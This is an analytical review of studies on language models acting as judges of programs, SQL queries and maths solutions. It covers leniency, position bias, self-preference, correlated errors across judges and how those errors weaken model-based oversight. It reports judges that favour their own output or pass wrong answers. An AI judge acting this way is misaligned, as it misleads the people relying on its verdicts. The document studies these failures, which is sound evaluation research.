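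### Judges with one answer for everything

All four CodeLlama models have the same macro F1 score on BIRD, which suggests that they gave every query the same verdict. The two untuned models also match each other's scores on Spider and GSM8K.

The score of a judge that uses only one label depends on how common that label is. Suppose that a share *p* of the programs really has it. The judge's precision on the label is *p* and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*). Its F1 on the other label is zero because it never uses it. Macro F1 is the average of the two:

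macro F1 = p / (1 + p), and therefore p = macro F1 / (1 − macro F1).

For Spider this gives 0.371/0.629, or about 59%, and for GSM8K about 63%. The Spider label must be "wrong", because the five non-reasoning models Anjum tested on Spider (1.1 to 13 billion parameters) had the same score and seem to have rejected every query.

On these queries, a larger untuned model ranked programs slightly better but was just as useless for accepting or rejecting them. The poor accept/reject results may partly be due to the threshold of one half. The score is the probability of "Yes" among all possible tokens, so it can fall below the threshold even when "Yes" is more likely than "No".

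Fine-tuning fixed the problem on Spider, where the 13B model's macro F1 rose to 67.2, compared with 54.9 for GPT-4-Turbo, although GPT-4-Turbo was better at ranking. But on BIRD, both fine-tuned models still rejected everything, even though the 13B model's discrimination accuracy rose from 49.4% to 62.1%. A developer who looked only at that accuracy would have missed the failure.

In Zhao and colleagues' tests on the easiest version of CodeJudge-Eval, the small models DeepSeek-Coder (6.7 billion parameters) and Mistral-Nemo (12 billion) probably accepted nearly every program. DeepSeek-Coder's accuracy was 10.4%, little more than the 9.6% it would have scored by accepting everything. None of the eight open models, nor GPT-3.5-Turbo, reached a macro F1 of 25.7, the score for choosing among the three labels at random. The four models specialised in code did no better as a group than the four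 general ones, and Mistral-Nemo, the largest of the eight, had the lowest score.

### A 1.5-billion-parameter model against a 13-billion one

Anjum's *When Reasoning Beats Scale* claims that, on these SQL queries, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters "outranks" models with 13 billion. The small model was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning that its developers trained it on reasoning written by that larger model. It wrote out its reasoning and then gave a verdict of true or false. Anjum used the probability it assigned to "true" in the verdict as the score for ranking.

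The reasoning model's headline result is an F1 87% higher than CodeLlama-7B's, 69.3 against 37.1, with the executability check applied to both. Without the check, the reasoning model scored 58.7, which is 58% above CodeLlama. But 37.1 is the score for rejecting every query. A coin toss would score about 50 on the same queries, about a third higher than CodeLlama. The reasoning model's 58.7 is better than a coin toss, so its verdicts contained some information, but much of its lead came from using both labels instead of rejecting everything.

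On discrimination accuracy, the small model did not outrank the large one: its 51.3% was close to chance and below CodeLlama-13B's 58.4%.

The claim has more support from a test of the whole system, in which a generator wrote several queries for each of 400 questions and the judge chose one. The chosen query was right for 56.0% of the questions with the reasoning model as judge and 54.0% with CodeLlama-13B, a difference of eight questions that could easily be luck. The reasoning model was ahead by seven on the 100 "hard" questions and by one in total on the other 300. Adding the executability check, a simple filter, removed the difference, and both judges scored 58.3%, as did CodeLlama-7B.

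A model with about a ninth of the parameters did as well as CodeLlama-13B in the full system. But CodeLlama is an older model from a different family, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

#### How much room the judge had to think

The reasoning model's 51.3% comes from a limit of 512 tokens per verdict, which often cut it off before it had answered. Anjum tried other limits:

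| Token limit | No usable verdict | Discrimination accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 94.3% | 2.0% | 42.9 |
| 400 | 50.8% | 32.0% | 61.9 |
| 512 | 23.6% | 51.3% | 58.7 |
| 700 | 8.9% | 55.3% | 55.8 |
| 1,024 | 6.1% | 56.2% | 55.2 |
| 2,048 | 5.9% | 56.0% | 55.3 |

With enough tokens to finish, the model got 56.2% of pairs right, still slightly below CodeLlama-13B. Its macro F1 fell as the token limit rose, and was highest when half of the verdicts were missing. A missing verdict received a score of −0.5, which presumably counted as a rejection. The model may have run out of tokens more often on long, complicated queries, which are also more likely to be wrong. If so, some of the F1 advantage came from the model failing to finish.

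Accuracy stopped rising after 1,024 tokens, and Anjum concludes from this that the model's reasoning has an inherent limit. A simpler explanation is that the model had already finished by then in 94% of cases, so raising the token limit could change almost nothing. Most of the extra tokens were repetition. Capping the length can't test whether the model would judge better if it reasoned for longer.

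The same 1,024-token limit makes it harder to interpret the earlier finding that adding the database's tables and columns to the prompt lowered accuracy and left more verdicts missing. Hit@1 still rose slightly, from 55.8% to 56.3%. The new prompt included an instruction to use the table list while working through the query, which probably made the model's reasoning longer, but the limit stayed the same. With a higher limit, the extra information might have helped.

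In a third test, Anjum replaced the score with a true-or-false verdict. The result matters to anyone using a commercial model that doesn't reveal its probabilities. Discrimination accuracy fell from 51.3% to 34.5%, because two queries with the same verdict tie and a tie doesn't count as a success. But the full system answered only three fewer questions correctly out of 400. When a judge only has to pick one query from a handful, a true-or-false verdict seems to work almost as well as a score.

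### The same model with reasoning on and off

Qwen3, a family of open models released in 2025, makes a cleaner comparison possible because users can switch its reasoning off. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, used the three smallest models as judges on RewardBench, showing each pair in both orders. In the benchmark's reasoning category, which consists of maths and programming problems, the results were:

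| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Computation with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.5% | 70.3% | 4.3 times as much |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 65.8% | 86.9% | 2.9 times as much |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.1% | 96.1% | 2.5 times as much |

Both size and reasoning helped, but reasoning helped more. The 1.7B model with reasoning beat the 4B model without it by almost ten points. The two take roughly the same amount of computation to run, assuming computation grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

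Other ways of using more computation helped the 4B model much less. Seven worked examples in the prompt raised its accuracy from 77.1% to 79.2% but required nearly nine times the original computation. Combining several verdicts took three times the computation and gave 77.8%. A reference answer written by the stronger model Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped most among these alternatives, giving 85.7%, and required little computation from the judge itself.

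Reasoning corrected about nine in ten of the mistakes the 4B model made without it and introduced new ones in fewer than 2% of pairs. It also made the model much less sensitive to the order of the answers. The share of maths and programming pairs on which the verdict stayed the same when the answers were swapped rose from 76% to 96%.

How much reasoning helped depended on the task. It improved the 4B model's score on ordinary chat by only one point, and for judging whether answers were safe, a written list of criteria worked better. The 0.6B model stayed below 50% on the safety pairs and the harder chat pairs with or without reasoning, so a model can be too small for reasoning to make it a good judge.

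RewardBench dates from 2024, so Qwen3's training data may have included some of its problems. The benchmark's pairs are also fairly easy by current standards. The 19-point gain is good evidence that reasoning improves a judge, but the 96% score doesn't reliably predict how well the same model would judge subtler mistakes.

### CodeJudgeBench

Jiang and colleagues built CodeJudgeBench from harder material. They took 1,055 programming-contest problems published between May 2023 and April 2025 and had strong models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write the answers. The benchmark's 5,352 pairs cover three tasks:

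- **Code generation** (2,103 pairs): the judge sees a problem and two programs, and picks the one that solves it.
- **Code repair** (2,409 pairs): it also sees a faulty program and its error message, and picks the repair that works.
- **Test generation** (840 pairs): it sees a problem and two proposed tests, each with an input and an expected output, and picks the test whose output is right.

Researchers tested 26 judges. In the table, "judge-tuned" means the developers trained the model specifically to evaluate answers. The number after an open model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

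| Judge | Type | Code | Repair | Tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 82.0% | 84.9% | 79.5% | 82.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Reasoning | 79.2% | 83.3% | 77.3% | 79.9% |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning | 76.9% | 78.2% | 74.1% | 76.4% |
| Claude 4 Opus | Reasoning | 75.9% | 81.4% | 71.8% | 76.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Reasoning | 77.2% | 77.0% | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | Reasoning | 72.9% | 74.2% | 74.8% | 73.9% |
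| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning | 74.9% | 75.1% | 67.3% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | Reasoning | 72.4% | 73.6% | 67.5% | 71.2% |
| R1-0528-Distill-Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 71.6% | 71.8% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Reasoning | 67.1% | 69.6% | 66.4% | 67.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Reasoning | 66.3% | 70.9% | 65.7% | 67.6% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus-14B | Reasoning | 69.4% | 62.6% | 66.7% | 66.2% |
| DeepCoder-14B | Reasoning | 65.9% | 68.5% | 63.5% | 66.0% |
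| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 71.2% | 71.5% | 54.1% | 65.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Reasoning | 64.2% | 69.0% | 61.0% | 64.7% |
| RM-R1-14B | Reasoning, judge-tuned | 65.5% | 67.8% | 56.0% | 63.1% |
| RM-R1-32B | Reasoning, judge-tuned | 65.8% | 63.9% | 58.2% | 62.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General | 58.3% | 65.9% | 53.2% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Code | 58.9% | 61.3% | 51.5% | 57.2% |
| Prometheus-14B | Judge-tuned | 59.1% | 62.8% | 49.3% | 57.0% |
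| Self-Taught-70B | Judge-tuned | 57.4% | 59.9% | 51.7% | 56.4% |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | Judge-tuned | 59.5% | 59.3% | 49.2% | 56.0% |
| AceCodeRM-32B | Judge-tuned | 57.8% | 51.5% | 56.6% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | General | 53.2% | 57.9% | 53.3% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | General | 53.2% | 55.0% | 51.4% | 53.2% |
| AceCodeRM-7B | Judge-tuned | 54.0% | 45.6% | 59.2% | 52.9% |

Each of the 17 reasoning models had a higher average score than any of the other nine models. Qwen3-8B beat both of the 70-billion-parameter judge-tuned models by more than nine points. The general models without reasoning training also wrote a short rationale before answering, because the prompt told them to solve the problem first, but this was evidently not enough to match the reasoning models.

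Size mattered less. Going from 8 to 14 billion parameters raised Qwen3's average by almost six points, with most of the gain on the tests, but going from 14 to 32 billion added only one. The larger RM-R1 did no better than the smaller one.

#### Training to judge and training to solve

Several of the open models are fine-tuned versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which allows a before-and-after comparison. RM-R1-14B was trained to draw up criteria and judge answers by them, and its average on CodeJudgeBench is 1.6 points lower than its parent's. The 32B version of RM-R1 scored 5.1 points lower than its own parent. AceReason-Nemotron-14B was trained to solve maths problems and then coding problems, and its average is 9.2 points higher than R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's. DeepCoder-14B, which was also trained on coding, gained only 1.3 points, so training to solve problems doesn't always help this much.

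These results seem to contradict those of Chen and colleagues, whose fine-tuned judges improved by 8 to 13 points. The training examples probably explain the difference. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the training data for judge-tuned models contains too little code and mostly reflects general human preferences. Chen and colleagues trained and tested their judges on the same kind of SQL queries.

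AceReason's result is also relevant to the argument by Kambhampati and colleagues that a model can't criticise well without "corrections data" in its training. Training this model to solve problems improved its judgement considerably, without any extra training in criticising other models' answers.

#### Shared mistakes

Jiang and colleagues also sorted the pairs into easy, medium and hard by counting how many of the best judges got each pair right, so those judges predictably did badly on the hard ones. But weaker judges, which presumably played no part in the sorting, did worse than chance on them. On the hard code-generation pairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 43.9% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 43.4%. If different judges made unrelated mistakes, these two should have scored at least 50%. Some wrong programs evidently look right to many models, and a vote among judges would not catch them.

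#### Order, authorship and comments

Swapping the order of the two answers changed some judges' accuracy by as much as 14 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and RM-R1-32B favoured the second answer on all three tasks. Qwen3-32B did better in code generation when the correct answer came first, but better in code repair when it came second, so a single adjustment could not correct its bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected.

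Accuracy also depended on which model had written the programs. When Jiang and colleagues showed 12 of the judges only the code, average accuracy was 79.5% on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet but 62.1% on those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of this gap arises because they kept a problem only if the same model had produced both a right and a wrong answer to it, and a stronger model does that on harder problems. But harder problems can't fully explain why the gaps between judges also changed. QwQ-32B beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 15 points on Claude's programs but tied with it on Gemini's.

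The judges were slightly more accurate when they saw more of the response. Average accuracy was 71.4% with the full response, 70.3% with only the code and its comments, and 69.3% with the comments removed. Jiang and colleagues recommend giving judges the full response, but this suits Qwen3 and RM-R1 better than the strongest judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was most accurate with code and comments alone. It is unclear why the extra text helps. An explanation can reveal a flaw in the reasoning behind the code, but a judge may also be responding to how confident the explanation sounds.

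The 2026 version of the benchmark shows the risk of relying on such text more clearly. Jiang and colleagues added misleading comments and renamed variables, and found that every judge was sensitive to these changes.

#### One program at a time

Pairwise judging beat pointwise scoring largely because pointwise scores often tied. When Jiang and colleagues asked judges to grade each program from one to five, the judges gave the correct and the wrong program the same grade about half the time. Qwen3-14B graded the correct program higher in 45.5% of pairs, graded it lower in 7.6%, and tied the rest. When its grades differed, the correct program therefore had the higher one 86% of the time. Breaking the ties at random would raise its accuracy across all pairs to 69%, slightly below the 72% it scored when comparing the programs directly.

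R1-Distill-Qwen-32B picked the correct program in 67% of direct comparisons. But when it graded programs separately, it gave the wrong program the higher grade 31% of the time and the correct one the higher grade only 21% of the time. A developer who needs to approve programs one at a time therefore can't assume that a judge that is accurate in direct comparisons will also grade single programs accurately.

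Comparing programs two at a time also becomes harder when there are more of them. In another test, each model being judged wrote five programs per problem, and a judge succeeded only if it preferred a correct program to every wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 81.9% of cases with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's programs, but in only 42.5% with its own. AceReason-Nemotron-14B did worse than Qwen3-14B here, despite its higher average in the main test. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to its position bias, since a judge that tends to favour one position is more likely to make at least one mistake over several comparisons.

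#### Judges of 2026

The best models in the table date from 2025, and no published study appears to give the accuracy of the current leading models on pairs this difficult. The closest figure is the 96% agreement that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 both reached on JudgeBench in the audit by Norman and colleagues. However, JudgeBench covers other subjects as well as code, and its problems are too easy to show differences between strong judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a nearly perfect score on JudgeBench's coding problems but scored 82% on CodeJudgeBench. Current models would probably score well above 82% on CodeJudgeBench.

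### How long a trained judge lasts

A judge trained on the mistakes of today's models will soon have to judge the output of newer ones. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured how this change affects judges. They divided nine generators into an older, weaker group (which solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style maths problems) and a newer, stronger group (42% to 50%). They used three methods to train each of three open models as judges on pairs of answers from one group or the other, producing nine judges per group. A judge got credit for a pair only if it chose the correct answer whichever order the two answers were shown in.

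All nine judges trained on the older group's answers did worse on the newer group's, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Eight of the nine judges trained on the newer answers also did worse on the older ones, which should have been easier. The judges had partly learned patterns specific to the models whose answers they trained on. Stronger models may also make mistakes that are harder to spot, which would help explain the first result but not the second.

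A fairer test compares judges with different training on the same answers. On the newer group's answers, judges trained on that group beat those trained on the older group by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The gains were smallest for judges trained only to imitate good explanations, and larger for those trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of good and bad explanations. Judges trained on the newer answers also did nearly as well on the older answers as judges trained on those, and sometimes better, so a developer loses little by replacing an old judge.

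Retraining judges from scratch may not be necessary. Singh and colleagues continued training three judges on the newer answers after they had been trained on the older ones, and two ended up within a point of judges trained only on the newer answers.

Judges had more trouble with new questions than with answers from new models. Singh and colleagues compared a judge's accuracy on fresh answers to questions from its training with its accuracy on answers to questions it had never seen. Accuracy was lower on the unseen questions in 17 of 18 cases, by as much as 10.2 points, and the largest of the three models had the biggest drops. Testing a judge on familiar questions will therefore overstate its accuracy on new ones. These figures are for maths, and a second dataset of multiple-choice questions gave broadly similar results. Neither dataset included programs, where new libraries and coding styles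 could make a judge's training go out of date even faster.

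## Whether a model judges better than it solves, and whose work it judges best

Researchers who gave models the same problems to solve and to judge have reached opposite conclusions about which the models do better.

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* (ICLR 2026) finds that models are often less accurate at judging than at solving the same tasks. This held for multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems. Models accept correct solutions more reliably than they reject wrong ones, which the paper calls epistemic bias. They also miss small, local errors in nearly correct solutions (perturbation insensitivity). They judge more accurately when the prompt includes explicit criteria, so part of the gap may come from vague instructions.

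Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), by contrast, found in *Hard2Verify* that models judged hard mathematics better than they solved it. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote step-by-step solutions to 80 problems from recent competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Mathematicians graded all 1,860 steps in the 200 solutions that were kept, and each model then judged its own steps. On all but a few problems, the models judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had written correctly.

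### How one judge can support both conclusions

Suppose that a model gets a share *s* of its answers right and then judges them all. The share of correct verdicts is

accuracy = TPR · s + (1 − FPR) · (1 − s),

where TPR and FPR are again the true and false positive rates. A judge that accepts everything has a TPR and an FPR of 1, so its accuracy is exactly *s*. To beat the solve rate, a model only has to catch more wrong answers than the number of correct ones it rejects.

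A verification rate above the solve rate doesn't show that a model is a good judge, because a model that misses most errors can also achieve it. GPT-4.1's published scores on Hard2Verify imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and 86% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts were right on about 63% of all steps, and it would have been right on 58% if it had accepted every step. GPT-5 was right on about 88%, so some models do judge these steps well.

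Many other tests use equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, which can change whether judging looks easier than solving. For example, a model might solve 90% of problems, accept 95% of correct answers and reject 60% of wrong ones. Its accuracy in judging its own answers would be 91.5%, so judging would look easier than solving. On a balanced set, the same model's accuracy would be 77.5%, and judging would look harder.

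A judge's accuracy also depends on whether it grades steps or whole solutions. Pandit and colleagues marked a step wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake, so a judge that finds one early error can grade many later steps correctly with little extra work. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote more than half of its steps correctly, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout. A judge could therefore be 94% accurate on whole solutions by rejecting all 72 without reading them.

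### Right answers with faulty reasoning

*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on which a judge that accepts everything scores zero. The researchers took correct solutions to maths problems and damaged the reasoning while keeping the right final answer. They shuffled the steps, removed an essential step, made the solution rely on a fact missing from the question, or made the argument circular. A judge that solves the problem itself and only compares final answers will miss these flaws.

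All nine reasoning models in the study solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. When grading the damaged solutions, o1 noticed a flaw in only 25.2%, GPT-5 in 51.6%, and Claude Fable 5, which did best, in 83.4%. The models had little trouble when the answer and the reasoning were both right or both wrong.

In one example, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The solution cites a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and asserts that there must be 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited it with an equation that it doesn't contain. This reading was generous but not absurd, because the solution does state that 20 plus its double is 60.

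Sun and colleagues attribute the failures to a bias towards confirming the answer. When they replaced the internal representation of a right final answer with that of a wrong one in open models, a substantial share of the verdicts flipped. This is good evidence that the final answer influences how the models judge the steps.

People showed a much smaller gap between solving and judging. The 195 adults solved 80.8% of their problems and spotted 74.5% of the damaged solutions. However, they saw only primary-school problems, while the models also graded harder ones and did worse on those. People were close to chance at noticing a missing step, perhaps because graders disagree about how much a solution must spell out.

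This bias probably matters less for programs, whose correctness doesn't depend on how odd the method is. It could matter more for plans, which can end with the right action and still contain an impossible step.

Checking an answer can also help a model solve a problem. In *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch*, Wu and Yao (2025) gave models a trivial or random answer, such as "1" for every maths problem, and asked them to check it before working out their own. Accuracy rose consistently across eight open models, which wrote about 20% to 50% more tokens. Wu and Yao argue that checking even a bad guess makes a model write down conditions it would otherwise overlook. These gains don't show that the models' verdicts are reliable.

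### The problem, the generator and the judge

Zhou and colleagues had each of 15 models judge answers from all 15 to problems in maths, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. They measured a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it, with 64 attempts per model.

Judges accepted more correct answers as problems became easier, but their ability to reject wrong answers showed no consistent trend. This is probably because judges often write their own solution and compare it with the one they are given. Their own solution is more often wrong on hard problems, and they then reject a correct answer because it disagrees with theirs. In the hard group, the judge's own solution was wrong in 39.1% of the cases where it rejected a correct answer.

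The generator's strength mainly affected how often judges caught wrong answers. On maths, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from the weak generator Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak generators often contradict themselves, whereas strong ones tend to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. Qwen3-32B belongs to the same family as the judge, so shared habits may explain part of this drop. But family can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern held for nearly all the judges.

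Judges' own ability to solve problems helped most on problems of medium difficulty, where judging accuracy rose almost linearly with solving ability. On hard maths problems, judging accuracy levelled off at about 65%, with correct and wrong answers weighted equally so that guessing would score 50%. On hard reasoning problems in ordinary language, better solvers were not better judges.

#### When a weaker model is good enough

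A good judge can make up for a weaker generator. On 181 fairly easy maths problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. Filtering both models' answers with GPT-4o cut the gap to 2.5 points. This case was unusually favourable, and over the full sets of problems, filtering closed 30% to 50% of the gap for most pairs of generators.

A weak judge also sometimes helped almost as much as a strong one, but mainly where neither helped much. On very easy problems, on very hard ones and when the generator was strong, filtering with Qwen2.5-7B raised accuracy almost as much as filtering with GPT-4o, and neither raised it by more than about ten points.

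### How much a judge adds, and for whom

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measure a judge by how much it improves a generator. Imagine sampling answers until the judge accepts one. With unlimited attempts, the chance that the accepted answer is right equals the judge's precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. The gain is therefore

gain = precision − s.

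Writing precision in terms of the two error rates gives

gain = s · (1 − s) · (TPR − FPR) / (TPR · s + FPR · (1 − s)).

The gain is zero if the judge accepts wrong and correct answers at the same rate. It cannot exceed 1 − *s*, so even a perfect judge adds at most five percentage points to a generator that is right 95% of the time.

Qwen2.5-72B's usefulness as a judge depends heavily on which model generated the answers. It accepted 32% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers and 83% of Qwen3-32B's. If both generators were right half the time and the judge accepted 90% of their correct answers, keeping only the accepted answers would raise accuracy by 24 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 2 points for Qwen3-32B.

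Lu and colleagues tested the measure on 144 pairs of generator and judge, allowing up to ten attempts per problem. It predicted the actual improvement well, and did so more accurately with ten attempts than with three.

One study compared models judging their own answers, answers from their own family and answers from other families. The nine benchmarks included maths, general knowledge, Sudoku and logic puzzles, but no programming tasks. Judging improved results least when models judged their own answers and most when they judged answers from other families. Models that were better at solving problems were no better at improving their own results by judging. They were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

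There are at least two explanations besides favouritism. When the judge is strong, models from other families are on average weaker generators, so their solutions contain more errors and more obvious ones. Reasoning models may also have already checked their own answers, which would leave fewer errors for a second check by the same model to find. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

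Hard2Verify also suggests that whether a model wrote a solution doesn't determine how well it finds the errors in it. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions, so GPT-5 was better at finding its own mistakes than Gemini's. All three judges found errors most easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest generator.

### Shared mistakes

A judge will catch many of a generator's errors if the two models fail on unrelated problems, but it will approve those errors if both fail on the same problems in the same way. Average accuracy doesn't measure this overlap, because the judge may be excellent on everything the generator gets right.

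*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two large sets of multiple-choice results to measure how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong.

| Set of results | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or shared an underlying architecture. More accurate models made more similar errors, even after allowing for company and architecture.

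The random baseline makes the overlap look somewhat larger than it is. Question writers choose wrong options to be tempting, so two people answering independently would also pick the same one more than a third of the time. But the cause hardly matters to someone relying on a judge. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, it overrated weaker models because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own were mistaken.

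*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces CAPA, a measure of similarity between models that adjusts for how often accurate models agree because both are right. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but defines chance agreement as the agreement expected between two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair being compared. Suppose two models each answer half of a set of ten-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 25% of the questions and they would choose the same wrong option on about 3%, so chance agreement is about 28%. If they actually agree on 60%, their CAPA score is about 0.45. The full measure uses the probabilities that each model assigns to the options, not only its final choice.

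Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether written answers from a range of models were right or wrong. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, but this correlation doesn't prove that similarity itself raises the marks. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

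Adding judges helps less if their errors overlap than if they are independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the standard formula for averaging correlated measurements, those ten provide about as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or 3.5, independent judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. In up to 28% of comparisons between two systems, one appeared significantly better only if the analysis ignored shared errors.

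None of these three studies measures shared errors on programs or plans specifically. The closest evidence for programs comes from CodeJudgeBench, where some judges did worse than chance on pairs that stronger judges also found hard.

### Does a judge prefer its own work?

A judge may favour its own answer because the answer is better, because it misses the mistake it made, or because it likes its own style. Only the last is self-preference in the ordinary sense, but counting how often models vote for their own answers combines all three. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known answers to separate out the cases where the judge's own answer was better. Stronger models favoured themselves more, but largely because their answers were better. The harmful cases, in which a judge preferred its own wrong answer, came mainly from tasks the judge was bad at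 solving.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings to control for quality. Nine models answered 596 prompts, mostly open questions and requests for summaries, and then scored one another's answers. In simplified form, the analysis fits

judge's score = a + b · (human score) + γ · (1 if the judge wrote it) + λ · (1 if a relative wrote it).

Here γ is the bonus a judge gives itself, and λ is the bonus it gives to other models in its family. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both gave themselves a bonus, two older Claude models gave themselves almost none, and Llama 3 8B marked itself down. GPT and Claude judges also gave a bonus to other models in their families. The bonuses were small, at around 0.02 when most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1, but the average scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by only about that much.

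The bonus a model gives its own output could come from favoritism or from failing to detect its own errors. If a model states something false and misses the error when judging, it scores the output higher than humans do, and the analysis counts the difference as self-preference. GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave themselves a larger bonus for logical correctness than for most other qualities, which is what missed errors would produce.

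Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found a way to separate self-preference from difficulty in judging the question. They took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and measured how strongly it preferred its own answer to a better one. They then replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured again. That difficulty affects both measurements, so the difference between them is a better estimate of self-preference. Averaged over all their tests, taking this difference removed 89.6% of the apparent self-preference.

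Their tests included short Python programs from a collection called MBPP+, with ground truth from running the code. For six of the 11 judges, the results were:

| Judge | Probability of choosing its own wrong program | Excess over another model's wrong program |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 50.1% | −0.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15.3% | 0.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.8% | 10.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37.8% | 6.5 points |
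| Llama-3.3-70B | 38.7% | 9.0 points |
| Gemma-2-27B | 41.0% | 8.4 points |

Llama-3.3-70B chose its own faulty program over a correct one 39% of the time, but would have chosen another model's faulty program about 30% of the time. It made most of these errors because it could not tell which program worked. The remaining nine percentage points reflect a real preference for its own code, though this estimate comes from only 63 programs. All of these judges are now old, and none is a reasoning model.

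The remaining preference could depend on an answer's style or on information about who wrote it. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed style as a factor by having ten models judge lists of story constraints that they or other models had picked from a shared pool. When the judges were not told who had picked a list, self-preference disappeared and even reversed slightly. Scores rose when a list was labeled as the judge's own and fell when it was labeled as another model's, whether or not the label was true. Removing authorship labels before judging is therefore an easy precaution, but it can't help a judge detect a mistake that the judge would have made itself.

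## Whether judges pass wrong outputs or fail correct ones

Two recent studies reached opposite results on whether language models more often pass wrong outputs or fail correct ones. In a National University of Singapore study, most of the 14 models tested accepted nearly every correct output but also most of the wrong ones. In a University of Sydney study, five models rejected a large share of correct programs and accepted few faulty ones. GPT-4o was a judge in both studies, so whether a model is too lenient or too strict probably depends heavily on what it judges and how it is asked.

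### Comments on students' programs

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) started with 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. Each of 14 models corrected every program and wrote comments to help the student. All 14 then judged whether each comment was valid, using the assignment, the corrected program and the test results. Experts labelled the comments from six of the models by hand. Of these 5,973 comments, 453 were invalid: 362 made a wrong suggestion, and 91 referred to code that wasn't in the student's program.

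Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments, but they also accepted more than 75% of the invalid ones. Because so few comments were invalid, a judge that accepted exactly 96% of the valid comments and 75% of the invalid ones would be right 91% of the time, slightly less often than one that accepted everything. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a summary by the team's research centre, AICET, describes this as "essentially rubber-stamping everything".

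Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, accepting only 46.5% of the invalid comments but also only 83.8% of the valid ones. Although Jain and colleagues present this as a sign that good generators can be poor judges, Gemini was better at telling valid comments from invalid ones than a judge that accepted 96% of the valid comments and 75% of the invalid ones. The gap between its two rates was 37 points, compared with 21 for the other judge. Its accuracy was still lower, at about 82%, because it rejected more of the valid comments, which made up 92% of the total.

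The judges also missed many of the same comments. Of the invalid ones, 26% got past all 14 judges. If each judge had missed 80% independently, only about 4% would have got past all of them. A majority vote accepted 81% of the invalid comments. Rejecting a comment whenever at least four judges objected lowered this to 69%, while accepting 95.5% of the valid ones. Rejecting a comment whenever any judge objected would still have accepted 26% of the invalid ones.

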